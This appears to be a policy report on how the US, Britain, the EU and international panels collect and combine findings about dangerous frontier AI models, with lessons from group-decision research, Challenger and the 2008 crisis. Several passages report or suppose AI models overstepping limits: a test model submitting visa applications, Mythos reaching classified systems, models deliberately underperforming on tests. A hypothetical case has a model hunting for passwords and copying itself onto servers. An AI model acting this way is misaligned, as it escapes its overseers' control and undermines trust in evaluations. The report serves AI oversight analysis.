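The Treasury is also the government's main cybersecurity partner for banks, and it has promised them that the results of their security scans will stay private and away from regulators. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* noted that this promise is hard to reconcile with a clearinghouse meant to share findings across government. A cautious bank might not report a flaw that a power company also has.

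### The gaps Congress's researchers found

The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) identified several gaps in the order. The order did not define a covered frontier model. It provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also did not make clear which agency should do what, or what resources each would have for technical work such as building the benchmark.

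The researchers also noted that the voluntary arrangement could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review ended before the testers found the problem. Another risk they raised is that the government gives hackers a better target by gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems.

The August framework may have settled the definition, but the public cannot check whether it did. The order's narrow focus on hacking is public. The law firm Cooley advised clients in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* that the order does not address AI governance beyond cybersecurity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it.

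### NSPM-11: the same agencies as users of AI

Three days after the order, Trump signed a second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It mostly aims to speed up the use of AI in military and intelligence work, but parts of it affect oversight. Defence, energy and intelligence officials are to form partnerships with willing companies through the NSA's AI Security Center. The partners can exchange threat intelligence, attack models together to find weaknesses, and help vet staff. Much of this is liaison work, and it gives the NSA a second means of access to developers, besides the 30-day review.

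The NSA and the director of national intelligence also had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The science adviser and the national cyber director review the methods before any publication. The memorandum calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government, similar to the emergency teams that Vaintrob recommended. It also makes foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection.

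Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen officials, but not to the commerce secretary, whose department runs the civilian testing centre, or to the health secretary. The public text defines "AI incident response", covering both malfunctions and attacks, but never uses the phrase again. It doesn't assign the task to anyone, though a classified annex may.

### CAISSI: a broad list of duties and $10 million

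CAISSI is the only testing body covered here with a public remit beyond hacking. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial systems. It leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable" ones such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including whether they contain backdoors. In addition, it helps develop voluntary standards and represents American interests abroad.

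It gets access to models by agreement. NIST reports voluntary agreements with several frontier developers, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic covered major new models before and after release. These agreements are separate from the order's 30-day window and matter most for subjects the order does not cover.

The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The proposed CAISI+ would cost at least six times as much to run. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed them within days. The replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

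CAISSI is still active. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. NIST has also published the centre's advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. But an official trying to judge a particular model needs that model's test results, and guidance only explains how others should test.

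Day-to-day control of the centre has been moving towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that, about six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Three senior CAISSI staff were to move to the White House and report to them. Critics fear for the centre's independence, but the change could help information flow, since Kratsios and Cairncross also have a say in the NSA's designations.

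### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on 4 October. Clayton chairs it, with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of technology; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce. They report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to MeriTalk. All four leaders kept their existing jobs.

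The task force adopted its charter and began a 120-day term at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Counting from that day, the term ends on 12 February 2027. The charter allows the White House to extend the work or transfer it elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

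CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how the leaders divided the tasks. Michael runs a committee on reporting and response, Kupor runs one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson runs one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the promises that developers made to the White House in September. The Labor Department covers effects on jobs.

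The members also commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". This report is the closest the American arrangement comes to assessing different risks together. Clayton said that Sacks, by then a former adviser, would lead a risk study.

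The task force must also give Trump a broader report. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* listed the report's subjects as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do. Members will also examine dangers to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply.

Clayton can read secret intelligence and has a direct line to the president, both of which the designers of CAISI+ wanted for their director. But the task force's known products are reports with a deadline, and a warning may be needed at any time. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the appointment but said it was still unclear what authority Clayton would have, and whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models.

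### Who receives an incident report?

Michael's committee is the best answer for now. He is assigned to work out how developers can give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". (A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.) The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require these warnings.

In October, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael still had to build the reporting system, so a company that wanted to comply could reasonably have called him, CAISSI as industry's official contact, or the NSA. De Mooy describes a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would have the Commerce Department pass reports of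 serious incidents to congressional leaders, which would put the department near the start of the reporting chain.

### The accord and its winter deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The one-page text is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) described four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers including hacking and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor provides a further check, and an independent committee of the board reviews compliance.

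The accord gave no dates. At a meeting with the task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to some, as CNA and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

- by 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold the board committee's first review.

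The auditors must be hired by a set date, but there is no deadline for finishing their work. It is also unclear how much of that work will reach the government. Kupor told CNBC in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk. Under that arrangement, an auditor would report an alarming finding to the board, and officials would need to know enough to ask about it. The January deadline also falls only twelve days before the task force's term ends, so Clayton's group will have little time to check whether the companies kept their promises.

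### Following a hacking result and a biological result

The public documents assign the steps as follows.

| Step | Hacking ability | Biological ability |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | NSA for classified tests, CAISSI for unclassified ones | CAISSI for unclassified tests; no public lead for classified ones |
| Decide that it is dangerous | NSA director, using a secret threshold | Nobody named |
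| Get access before release | Up to 30 days under the order, if the developer agrees | CAISSI's voluntary agreements |
| Organise the repair or defence | Gold Eagle and CISA | Nobody named |
| Receive incident reports | Michael's committee, through a system under development | The same committee, probably |
| Combine it with other findings | Task force, until February | Task force and the science advisers' report |

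In the invented water company example, the model can reach the pump controls, and its release is planned in five weeks, but the repair takes thirteen. If the developer volunteers the model, the NSA can test it, designate it and use the 30-day window. Gold Eagle can push for a patch to the flaw in the pump controller. The order requires CISA to help local utilities get security tools, and Kupor's committee covers critical infrastructure. The people at each body would know that the finding was their responsibility.

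Thirty days is too short to cover the repair, so the developer would have to keep the model among trusted partners for almost nine more weeks. No public document specifies who should ask the developer to do this. The Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates drinking water, has no named role in the order either, and its engineers may not have clearance to read the benchmark result.

A real finding from June was passed on in a less orderly way. Intelligence agencies tested Anthropic's Mythos model through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing software, and within hours the model found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems. Warner told a Senate banking hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and attributed the claim to the head of the NSA. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that finding the weaknesses did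 not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The testers' warning reached a senator, but it seems to have become a stronger claim than the test supported on the way, and nobody was responsible for issuing an agreed version.

Suppose a CAISSI biologist finds that an unreleased model can help a beginner through most of the work of making a dangerous virus. If the model is only average at hacking, it falls below the NSA's threshold and the 30-day window does not apply, so CAISSI must rely on its own agreement with the developer. CAISSI's list of partner agencies includes Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, but not the health department, which had a place in TRAINS through the National Institutes of Health. The list is not exhaustive, and the biologist may well know whom to call, but the system then depends on her contacts.

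She also faces a secrecy problem, because confirming the result might require details about the virus that she cannot handle in an unclassified laboratory, and no public document names the agency that would take over. The defence is also harder to organise, because a virus cannot be patched like software. Officials might ask companies that make DNA to order to screen for certain sequences, or ask hospitals to watch for unusual cases, but Gold Eagle has no biological equivalent to coordinate this. The most likely way to escalate the result is through Kratsios, who helps manage CAISSI and attended the December meeting with the companies, but this depends on one person holding two posts.

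There is a similar uncertainty about reports of misuse. In September Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped several attempts by scientists to use its Claude model for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. Such attempts would have to count as "other issues" in Michael's reporting system, because they are neither breaches nor hacks, and a scientist with a plausible reason for asking might not need a jailbreak.

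Biosecurity is one of the science advisers' three subjects, so they could fill some of these gaps by recommending a biological threshold, a lead agency for classified tests and a permanent place for the health department. But if the White House lets the task force lapse on 12 February, the NSA, CAISSI and Gold Eagle will keep producing findings, and no public document names an office that would combine those findings.

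## How have Britain, the European Union and international bodies arranged it?

Britain gives its experts a direct route to the prime minister but no power over developers. The European Union has power over developers, and its law lets a panel of independent scientists ask officials to investigate a model. Two international panels combine knowledge from many countries, but they assess research and do not test models. Britain has come closest to creating a synthesising office, although it planned a team of only about four people.

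### The British institute's teams

The AI Security Institute divides most of its experts by the kind of harm they study. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six subjects: hacking, other crime, science that could help someone make weapons, systems that act without human control, manipulation of people's views, and the effects of widespread AI use on society. Two more groups support all six. One works on the science of evaluation to make the tests more accurate. The other gives models extra training so that they perform as well as they can, because a poor score might otherwise mean only that the testers had used the model badly.

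This is close to the structure that seems best for a warning body, which has departments divided by risk and some shared specialists. Before testing starts, the hacking team draws up attack scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. It then works out which skills a model would need for each scenario and builds tests of those skills. It had more than 80 automated tests when it published the agenda. These often fail to show the most a model can do, so specialists in hacking and AI also probe models by hand. The crime researchers work in a similar way with the Home Office and law enforcement.

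The AI Security Institute's website lists a budget of £66 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's, and more than 100 technical staff. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government also promised £100 million for a national laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

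Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could give the institute a right to test models. The interruption to its access that began in September lasted 17 days, more than half the 30-day window that American testers get under the US order.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on testing models before release. They suggest that it support British testing firms and study how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. This would make the institute less vulnerable to a diplomatic dispute, but ministers would probably learn less about the newest models, which are the most likely to surprise them.

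### Who combines the findings in Britain?

The UK government's first arrangement was a central risk team in the science ministry. Its paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* described a new central function whose multidisciplinary staff would assess and monitor AI risks across all sectors. In theory, this team could have compared the institute's test results with a hospital regulator's complaints and a bank supervisor's concerns.

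Other departments do not have to tell the central team anything. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages each department to keep a log of its AI risks and share it with that team and the Government Digital Service, which runs shared online services. The logs mostly concern departments' own AI projects, so they would include a chatbot that gives bad advice about benefits but might not include a model that could attack the electricity grid.

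In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science ministry. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the institute, and the culture department took over the Government Digital Service. AI regulation went to the business department, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. The UK government fact sheet on the changes does not mention the central risk team. A civil servant with a worrying log entry therefore has at least two departments to which they might report it, and no clear way to reach the team that was supposed to compare entries.

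The AI Security Institute also planned its own small team to combine findings. An undated job advertisement from before the break-up, *AI Risk Analysis Lead*, was for someone to manage up to three analysts. The team would answer officials' questions about emerging risks and produce a new quarterly report on the likelihood and impact of each. The leader needed a high security clearance and experience in risk analysis or intelligence assessment, and would represent the institute at meetings across government.

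This describes the work of a synthesising office well, though on a very small scale. If the institute filled every post, it would have one analyst or manager for about every 25 technical staff. The leader was expected to build networks across government, but the advertised responsibilities did not include authority to demand findings from other departments.

A more senior unit, the AI Taskforce, now sits in the same office as the institute. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister. The taskforce itself reports to the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the taskforce's fundamental purpose is to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy, which includes economic growth and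 wider use of AI in public services. Trying to get hospitals to adopt AI would make it awkward for the taskforce if it also had to tell ministers that the latest models are unsafe.

Personal connections help link the taskforce and the institute. Ollie Ilott, the official who leads the taskforce, was a founding director of the institute, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) and the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* together show. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung, the institute's new vice-chair, would also be the taskforce's security adviser. She can pass findings between the two bodies without waiting for a quarterly report. However, she was stepping back from two full-time jobs, one of them as the prime minister's adviser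 on AI, and the government had not yet chosen a successor for that post.

### From a letter to a cabinet committee

In late November 2026 the institute showed that it could reach the prime minister quickly, when its directors briefed Andy Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reported their warning that signs of this might appear only after it had begun.

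Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and discussed it with a parliamentary committee the same day. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

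The communication was impressive because Parliament heard about the directors' uncertainty. Such uncertainty was lost when an American senator described what Mythos had done to classified systems. But no developer had to do anything as a result. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported both events but did not link the delay to Burnham's request.

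The cabinet committee lets British ministers consider different AI risks together, but they will still need someone to prepare the papers, as the Joint Intelligence Committee does for secret intelligence.

Britain is also moving towards some compulsory reporting. Narayan announced in October that the government would amend its cyber security bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses, and to ensure that serious incidents can be properly reviewed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* noted that much depends on which organisations the rules cover. The institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department will jointly plan how to contain AI agents that cause harm.

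### The European AI Office

The European Union started with a law. The Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 puts the European Commission, the EU's executive, in charge of supervising general-purpose models, and the Commission does this through its AI Office. When the Commission organised the office in 2024, it created five units:

- AI safety;
- regulation and compliance;
- excellence in AI and robotics;
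- innovation and policy coordination;
- AI for societal good.

It also provided for a lead scientific adviser. The safety unit is the nearest equivalent to Britain's institute. Like the British taskforce, the office has to encourage the use of AI as well as guard against its dangers.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which in the Act means a risk of large-scale harm arising from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

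If a developer's documents leave questions open, the office can evaluate the model itself, and can ask for its source code to do so. When an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026.

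### The qualified alert, step by step

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The Commission selects the members, and a 2025 regulation limits their number to 60. They advise the AI Office on testing methods and on which models belong in the strictest category. Article 90 also lets them warn the office about a particular model through a "qualified alert", which follows a four-step procedure.

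1. **Suspicion.** The panel must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category.
2. **The written alert.** The panel gives its reasons, describes the facts and names a point of contact at the developer. It can include information that it gathered on its own initiative.
3. **Notice to member states.** Before using its powers, the Commission informs the European AI Board, on which every EU country has a representative.
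4. **The decision.** The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, for example by demanding documents or testing the model. The AI Office must tell the board about any measures it takes.

Article 90 allows the Commission to investigate after an alert but does not oblige it to, and sets no deadline for a decision. There is a reasonable case for this discretion, since a panel of 60 could otherwise tie up the safety unit with weak alerts. But requiring the Commission to reply in writing within, say, two weeks would add little work and make a good alert harder to ignore.

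Only the panel can send a qualified alert. A worried employee, a university laboratory or a foreign institute would have to persuade the panel to send one, or approach the AI Office informally. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate right to complain about its developer.

Panel members may find it harder to get evidence than attention. They do not work inside developers, and the Act does not give them routine access to models. They can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but they have to show why they need it, which may itself require some evidence. The threshold of "reason to suspect" makes this easier, because published research or strange behaviour in a product on general sale could be enough.

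The Act is weaker on unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. An alert about an unreleased model might therefore fail on legal grounds, even if the scientists were right about the danger.

The procedure has little track record because Article 90 has applied only since August 2026. The article does not require anyone to publish alerts, so a lack of public alerts would be weak evidence that the panel had sent none.

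### Two panels that combine knowledge across countries

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well the safeguards work, but it does not recommend policies. Its authors also published two shorter updates in late 2025, because the field changes too quickly for annual reports alone.

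This work synthesises research but does not monitor particular systems. The contributors could conclude from several experiments that models increasingly recognise tests, but they cannot tell a minister whether a model about to be released does so unless somebody tests that model.

The two kinds of work help each other. A tester who sees a model underperform on purpose can use the report to see whether other researchers have found the same thing. A government with no testing laboratory can use it to check a developer's claims. But an official who received only the annual report would learn a good deal about the subject in general and get very little warning.

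The United Nations panel does similar work with a broader membership. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. They serve as individuals and cover only non-military AI. Each year they are to write a summary that informs policy without prescribing it, and present the summary at a UN meeting on AI governance.

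Before the Assembly settled on this design, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a more political one. Independent experts would write the annual report, and a council of 40 countries would approve it. Any country on the council could add a dissenting footnote, and a two-thirds majority could change the text. Morse and colleagues argued that governments would be more likely to use a report they had helped approve. They may be right, but two-thirds of the council could also have softened an inconvenient finding. The Assembly chose a panel of individuals without such a council.

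The proposal by Morse and colleagues is more useful on how to combine expertise. Four working groups would each have studied one part of the subject, and the committee above them would have included the groups' chairs and some generalists. The generalists might have been asked to draft the combined report. Morse and colleagues wanted to settle who would draft it before anyone was appointed, because the experts would also have full-time jobs elsewhere. The committee would have included people holding every credible position on a disputed question, so that readers could see where the experts disagreed.

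### The network of national institutes

The national institutes have their own network, which began in November 2024 with the European Union and nine countries, including Britain and the United States. Members have tested models together to find out why teams get different results. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several institutes use Inspect, free testing software from Britain's institute. If a Japanese and a British team run the same test with the same software, a difference in their results is more likely to come from the model.

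Countries can use common methods and still not tell each other about dangers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed the preparations of 24 countries. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and the exchange of risk information across borders was another clear gap. Countries seem to have found it easier to set up institutes than to agree on what information they must share with other countries, although the assessment relied on public information up to the end of August 2026 and may have missed confidential exchanges between allies.

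### How a finding becomes an official action

| Arrangement | Who produces the finding | Who receives it | What must happen next | What officials can force a developer to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office and prime minister | Ministers decide | Nothing on the institute's authority |
| European Union | AI Office, or the scientific panel through an alert | European Commission | The Commission decides whether to investigate | Supply information, reduce risks, restrict or withdraw a model |
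| International AI Safety Report | Experts reviewing research | Governments and the public | Nothing | Nothing |
| UN panel | Experts reviewing research | UN member states | The panel presents its report | Nothing |
| Network of institutes | National testers | Other institutes | Depends on each country | Nothing |

The finding about a dangerous virus from the American example would meet different obstacles in each place. If the developer had given Britain's institute access, the institute's science team might find the problem before release and tell the company and the Cabinet Office within days. Ministers could ask for a delay and warn hospitals. If the company refused to wait, the institute would have no legal power to stop the release.

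In Brussels, the panel would probably not know about the model until it went on sale. The panel could then send an alert, and the Commission could investigate and eventually restrict the model, though this might be too late if the model were open-weight.

Together, the two systems could in principle do better if British testers found the danger early and European officials prepared to act on the day of release. But the British institute cannot send a qualified alert, so it would have to pass its result to the AI Office or the panel informally, and its agreement with the developer might not allow that.

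## Why can a body full of experts miss the big picture?

Even if an oversight body received every finding about a model, its experts could still fail to put the findings together. Fragmented expertise means that each specialist knows a part and nobody assembles the whole. It can happen without anybody being careless or secretive. Psychologists have produced it many times with cooperative volunteers who had only a few pages to read.

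### Three facts that look harmless

Suppose three specialists meet to decide whether to warn the minister about a new model. All three know that the model passed its standard tests, that its safeguards are better than its predecessor's, and that nobody has reported an incident. Each also knows something the other two do not.

| Specialist | What only this person knows | Why it looks harmless |
|---|---|---|
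| Hacking | Given a server's password, the model copied itself there in two runs out of ten | The alarm threshold is five in ten, and users rarely give the model passwords |
| Model behaviour | When a task stalls, the model searches nearby files for passwords | The test computer held only fake ones |
| Developer liaison | Next month the developer will leave the model running for days on computers where engineers keep passwords | The engineers have worked this way for years |

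The model searches for passwords, sometimes copies itself after finding one, and will soon run unmonitored on systems that contain real passwords. If any one of these facts were untrue, there would be much less to worry about, so each specialist had a fair reason to file their own finding as minor.

The hacking specialist judged her result by a threshold designed for her subject alone. That threshold is valid only if the model will not have a password, and only her colleague in the behaviour department has evidence that it might.

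Her result also loses its qualifications as it moves up the organisation. She wrote "two runs in ten, if it has a password". The department's monthly summary shortens this to "below threshold", and the director's briefing shortens it again to "passed". The behaviour specialist might have noticed the password condition, but the first edit removed it.

An oversight body can also miss a question because no one is assigned to it. One department studies what the model can break into, another studies how it behaves, and the liaison follows the company's plans. Nobody is responsible for asking whether the model could get out of the developer's computers next month.

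The specialists' meeting is unlikely to bring out all the worrying facts. Suppose each specialist has a 50% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. Three people know each reassuring fact, so the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Only one person knows each worrying fact, so the chance that it comes up is 50%. All three reassuring facts would come up in about 67% of meetings, and all three worrying facts in only 12.5%. Real discussions may be worse, because people who already think the model is fine tend to mention facts that support that view.

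### The student election experiment

Psychologists call this arrangement of facts a hidden profile. The facts everybody knows favour the wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what its members know separately. In the founding experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) gave students descriptions of three invented candidates for student body president. The students read the descriptions alone, gave them back, and then met in groups of four to choose the best candidate.

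There were 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. All three had four bad points, and the remaining facts were neutral. Some groups got everything. In the others, the researchers divided the facts so that each student saw a misleading selection. In one version, the division for A and B looked like this:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
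| Good points each student read | 2 | 4 |
| Bad points each student read | 4 | 1 |
| Good points the group had between them | 8 | 4 |
| Bad points the group had between them | 4 | 4 |

Of the 18 groups in which everyone had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided facts. In the version shown in the table, individual support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards, so talking made the error more common. The researchers had warned all the students that their colleagues might have different information.

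They also ran a second version of the divided condition, in which two members of each group read material favouring B and the other two read material favouring C. They hoped the disagreement would force a more thorough exchange, but only 12% of these groups chose A. In both versions, every group that chose A started with at least two members who already preferred it.

### How well does the result hold up?

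In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 studies in a meta-analysis of hidden profiles, where the information needed for the best decision is split among a group's members. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

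In *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report two main correlations with decision quality: 0.56 for how much of the privately held information a group brought out, and 0.25 for how far the discussion concentrated on that information. Squaring these figures shows that the two measures account for about 31% and 6% of the variation in decision quality, respectively. Bringing out each private fact seems to matter more than discussing it at length.

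*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, an earlier meta-analysis of 72 studies (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009), found that teams shared more when their members were similar and when more of them could have reached the right answer alone. The teams with the most to gain from sharing therefore shared the least, and an oversight body of biologists, hackers and diplomats would be one of them. However, the link between sharing and performance was much weaker for objective measures such as profit (0.21) than for people's ratings of a team (0.51), so the practical benefit of better sharing may be smaller than the laboratory results suggest.

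Sharing the facts may not be enough either. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation by Faulmüller and others that almost half of groups would still fail if their members exchanged every fact, because people judge new information in light of the preference they already have.

There are good reasons not to apply the 1985 percentages directly to AI monitoring. The students had to rely on memory, whereas an analyst can reopen a report. They also had less at stake and less practice working together. In a crime-solving experiment, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found in *Group composition and decision making* that groups that included people who knew one another did better than groups of strangers when the critical clues were divided among members. This favours a permanent oversight body over an emergency team that has just met.

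But the same basic problem affects clinicians. *Zoom and its Discontents*, a paper on group decisions in children's heart care, cites research in which clinical teams made significantly more wrong diagnoses when a case contained a hidden profile. AI monitoring also has difficulties that the student experiments left out, since the students could all understand one another's facts and had no commercial reason to keep quiet. The effect probably occurs in oversight bodies too, but nobody has measured its size there.

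### Challenger and structural secrecy

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The fault was in the O-rings, rubber seals meant to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F (2°C).

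The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA had come to accept the risk over the preceding years. In *Changing NASA* (2006), she uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure keeps the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious a problem is. This can happen even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring on the second shuttle flight. The design did not allow for this, but engineers examined the damage, calculated that the seal could tolerate more, and accepted it. That decision became the starting point for the next one. Flights with damage alternated with flights that had little or none, so the engineers thought they understood the problem. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the "normalization of deviance".

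NASA did have people whose job was to challenge such judgements. Before each launch, engineers had to defend their risk assessments in a four-level review that was open and deliberately adversarial. But the reviewers depended on the project engineers for information and analysis, so when those engineers concluded that the damage was acceptable, the reviewers approved it. NASA's internal safety staff relied on the agency for funding and could not run independent tests. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected only occasionally.

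On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, 34 people in three places discussed the cold weather by teleconference. Nobody had told the safety staff about the call. Managers normally required proof that a launch was safe, but this time they asked the worried engineers to prove that it was unsafe. The engineers did not have the data to do so.

By that evening the engineers had raised the crucial concern, so the case was no longer a hidden profile. People with more authority rejected the concern. Better sharing in earlier years might have changed what the managers believed, but sharing alone would not have given the engineers the power to stop the launch.

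The official inquiry recommended a central safety office with direct authority over all of NASA's safety units. NASA created the office without that authority, and the local safety units still got their money from the activities they were checking. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia was lost after a piece of foam struck its wing during launch. Engineers had tried to get satellite images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers blocked the attempts because the engineers had not followed proper procedure.

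A synthesising office that receives only the departments' conclusions would be in much the same position as NASA's reviewers. To notice that "below threshold" depended on a missing password, it would need the original results and the ability to order another test.

### The British Academy's letter to the Queen

In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had seen the credit crunch coming. The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a forum on her question. Besley and Hennessy (2009) sent her the answer in *The Global Financial Crisis*.

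They wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, though not its timing or exact form. There were many specialists, and one large bank reputedly employed 4,000 risk managers, but the specialists mostly calculated the risk of one part of financial activity at a time. In the letter's words, "Everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly", but no single authority had jurisdiction over the connected problems that resulted.

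Britain had a committee for this purpose, staffed jointly by the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which regulated financial firms. According to the British Academy's *Financial and Economic Horizon-Scanning*, a second letter sent in February 2010, the regulator had spent much of the decade on how firms conducted their business, while the Bank had concentrated on monetary policy and cut back its work on financial stability. The Treasury was ultimately responsible for bringing everything together but failed to. A defence ministry study in 2003 and a government science office paper in 2006 had each warned about part of the danger.

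A second forum in December 2009 discussed whether the government should produce a regular summary drawing on all these sources. Even after the crisis, no person or institution volunteered to lead that work. The letter ended by suggesting that the Queen ask for a monthly summary herself, since officials would find it hard to refuse her.

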